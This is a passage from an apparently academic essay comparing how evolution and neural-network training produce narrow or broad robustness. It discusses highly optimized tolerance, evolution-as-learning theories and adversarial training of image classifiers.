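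This effect can be strong in the selection model. Suppose a gene lowers b1 from 1 to 0.5 but raises b2 from 1 to 2. If temperature has a variance of 1 and salinity an average variance of 0.01, the sum b1²σ1² + b2²σ2² falls from 1.01 to 0.29. Selection strongly favours the gene, even though the gene quadruples the squared error that a change in salinity causes. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models a related case, in which mutations that help in the current environment but harm in another can spread even though the environment keeps changing.

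### Highly optimized tolerance

Highly optimized tolerance is a theory of why systems tuned for expected disturbances can be fragile to unexpected ones. Carlson and Doyle describe it in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000) and apply it to engineering and evolution.

The model is a forest on a 32 × 32 grid, in which each square is empty or holds one tree. A spark lands on one square, with some areas more likely to be hit than others. If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree after a spark.

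In one version, Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always where it gave the highest expected yield. This produced compact stands of trees separated by firebreaks, with yields above 0.9. The firebreaks were closer together where sparks were more common.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best size for each patch of trees in a continuous version of the model:

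```
best patch area  ∝  1 / (spark probability)^(2/3)
```

If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one half of the forest, the patches there should be 100 times larger. Suppose each of those patches covers 10% of the forest, and each patch in the other half covers 0.1%. The same total length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into equal patches of about 0.33%. The table shows the share of the forest that an average fire would burn, leaving out the land used for firebreaks.

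| Layout | Usual sparks | Sparks equally likely everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the usual sparks | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% |

Under the usual sparks, the tuned forest loses a third as much as the evenly divided one, but it loses about 15 times as much when the pattern changes. Carlson and Doyle report a similar fragility in their own model. When they tuned a forest to a bell-curve pattern of sparks and then exposed it to an even pattern, larger fires became more likely than smaller ones. One misplaced tree in a firebreak can also let a fire spread into the next patch.

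The harm comes from a limited resource, since every metre of firebreak built in the familiar danger zone leaves a metre less for elsewhere. The simple selection model has no such limit, so it predicts that unused protection will drift, while highly optimized tolerance predicts that it will be removed.

#### Evidence from biology

Carlson and Doyle point out that organisms withstand many disturbances but can be extremely sensitive to a change in one gene. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they argue that complex structure and this mixture of robustness and fragility inevitably go together.

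The immune system is a plausible example of a limited resource. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* describes a model in which memory cells tuned to past infections gradually replace naive cells that could respond to new ones. The body becomes better protected against common infections and more vulnerable to rare ones, even if its cells do not deteriorate. Because this happens within one lifetime, it shows how the trade-off could work, but not that stabilizing selection produces it.

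Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, applied the theory to three computer models of the cell cycle. They measured how sensitive each model was to changes in its parts, and found that cancer drugs in clinical trials targeted fragile mechanisms. But sensitivity to a damaged part differs from sensitivity to an unfamiliar environment, and the models do not include which disturbances the cells' ancestors met.

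*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that networks with linear dynamics cannot maximize both performance and robustness to changes in their connections. This supports the idea of a trade-off, but the trade-off is between robustness and performance, not between robustness to familiar disturbances and robustness to unfamiliar ones.

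#### Criticisms

Newman and colleagues object that the theory assumes a designer who cares only about average yield. They gave very large fires extra weight, as a risk-averse forester would. On a 128 × 128 grid, this lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, while making disastrous fires much rarer. They also expect these forests to hold up better when the pattern of sparks changes, because their largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

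Whether evolution is risk-averse depends on whether a rare disaster hits the whole population at once or hits individuals independently. Selection for protection is stronger when the whole population is hit, so evolution should leave less fragility to these shared disasters than the original model suggests. This applies only to disasters that recur often enough for selection to act.

The model also fits real forest fires poorly. It predicts that the frequency of fires above a given size falls as that size to the power of −3/2, but Newman and colleagues cite a measured exponent of −1/2. Carlson and Doyle stress that they did not intend the model to be realistic.

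Testing highly optimized tolerance in organisms is harder, because biologists rarely know which disturbances a mechanism evolved to resist. If they classify a disturbance as unexpected only after it does damage, almost any organism will seem to fit the theory. The theory therefore explains well how limited resources can cause narrow protection, but it is weak evidence that they usually do so in nature.

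### Can evolution learn?

The comparison would be stronger if selection and training changed networks in the same way. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that formal links between evolution and learning could help explain how populations become better at evolving, how ecosystems become organized, and how new kinds of individual arise.

Watson, Mills and colleagues describe these links in detail in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015). In many models, a gene's activity depends on a weighted sum of the activities of other genes, much as an artificial neuron's output depends on its inputs. A mutation changes one connection, and selection tends to keep the change if it improves fitness. Neural-network training usually calculates each change from the network's error. Watson and colleagues note that both methods move a connection in the same direction, at least when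 each change affects only one connection.

Selection could then, without foresight, prepare a population for conditions it has not met. It improves a network on past conditions, and the network may capture a pattern that new conditions share. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives limb length as an example. If development makes all limbs lengthen together, a change in height needs fewer separate mutations. Kouvaris and colleagues' imaginary insects are another example, in which some networks produced new combinations of familiar parts.

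These examples concern the ability to produce new forms, but Watson and colleagues also discuss buffering. When the current form is the best available, selection can strengthen the connections between features that occur together. This resembles Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active at the same time.

Suppose five genes should all be on, and each pushes the other four towards its own state. If a disturbance turns one gene off, the other four turn it back on, whether the cause was heat, a mutation or a chemical that no ancestor had encountered. If a disturbance turns four genes off, the same connections turn the fifth off as well. This kind of protection depends on how much of the pattern survives and hardly at all on whether the disturbance is familiar, so it could be much broader than the protection in the two-variable model.

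#### Objections

*Evolution and Learning* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016) responds to Watson and Szathmáry. Livnat develops a related view in *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* (2017), arguing that mutation also connects evolution with learning. On this view, genes that work together are more likely to fuse, because cells tend to activate them at the same time and in the same place.

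Livnat's main example is a pair of genes, *TRIM5* and *CypA*, that fused independently in at least two groups of monkeys and apes. The fused gene appears to protect against some viruses. Selection could explain why both fusions survived, but artificial fusions with some other *TRIM* genes also protect, so selection does not fully explain why *TRIM5* was involved each time. Two fusions are little evidence for a general theory, and Livnat acknowledges that the theory lacks a detailed list of mechanisms. If the theory is right, mutations in unused sensitivities may be less random than the drift model assumes.

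*Natural Induction* (2024) shows that a purely physical network can improve its solutions without reproduction or selection when its connections slowly give way under strain. The paper suggests that when selection acts on a developmental network, more of the learning may come from the network's own dynamics and less from selection. If so, two populations with the same history could handle new conditions differently because their developmental processes differ.

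Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, go much further than Watson and Szathmáry and try to describe all evolutionary processes as learning. But we can't predict how well a process will transfer just from knowing that it is a form of learning. PGD training, FGSM training and training on noise all adjust a network by gradient descent, but they protect against very different perturbations.

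### From networks to organisms

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) comes closest to using machine learning to predict how organisms respond to new conditions. Frank treats a population's past as training data and new environments as test data. If past environments varied mostly in one direction, selection tunes the organism's responses in that direction and leaves its responses in other directions poorly tuned. This is consistent with the noise penalty.

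Frank adds that larger systems should generalize better. In a small network, a new environment may expose one large error, while a network with many more adjustable parameters can spread the error over many small mismatches. Frank therefore predicts that yeast generalizes better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. The article presents no new data to test this.

The evidence on robustness gives this prediction only limited support. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, yet training it on ℓ∞ perturbations gave it almost no protection against some of the unseen attacks. Frank's argument concerns errors on new inputs in general, whereas attacks are designed to find the worst ones, so a large network could do well on most new inputs and still do badly under attack. Kouvaris and colleagues also found that their simulated gene networks generalized best with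 a penalty on the number of connections, whereas Frank expects more connections to help.

Narrow transfer in networks shows that optimizing a system against some disturbances can leave it vulnerable to others. Biologists could already derive this from the selection model, so the network results add little where the two equations match. Elsewhere, the results may depend on things organisms lack, such as a worst-case search or the need to distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

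### From organisms to networks

Broad robustness in an organism is weak evidence that a trained network will also be broadly robust. A cell's protein-folding machinery acts on damaged proteins whatever caused the damage. A standard image classifier has no comparable mechanism, and training it on more kinds of noise does not necessarily create one.

Biology can still suggest designs, such as feedback that restores a familiar pattern regardless of what disturbed it. Developers would need to test such a design directly on unseen attacks, because an attacker can search for disturbances that push the network into the wrong familiar pattern. Chance disturbances in nature rarely do this so precisely.

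A simulation could show how much the method of optimization affects transfer. Researchers could start with identical gene networks, train some by gradient descent and evolve others by mutation and selection, and expose both groups to the same variation in temperature while holding salinity constant. If both groups became equally robust to temperature changes but differed in their sensitivity to salinity, the method would affect transfer. Adding a shared repair mechanism to half the networks in each group would show whether the mechanism affects transfer more than the method does.
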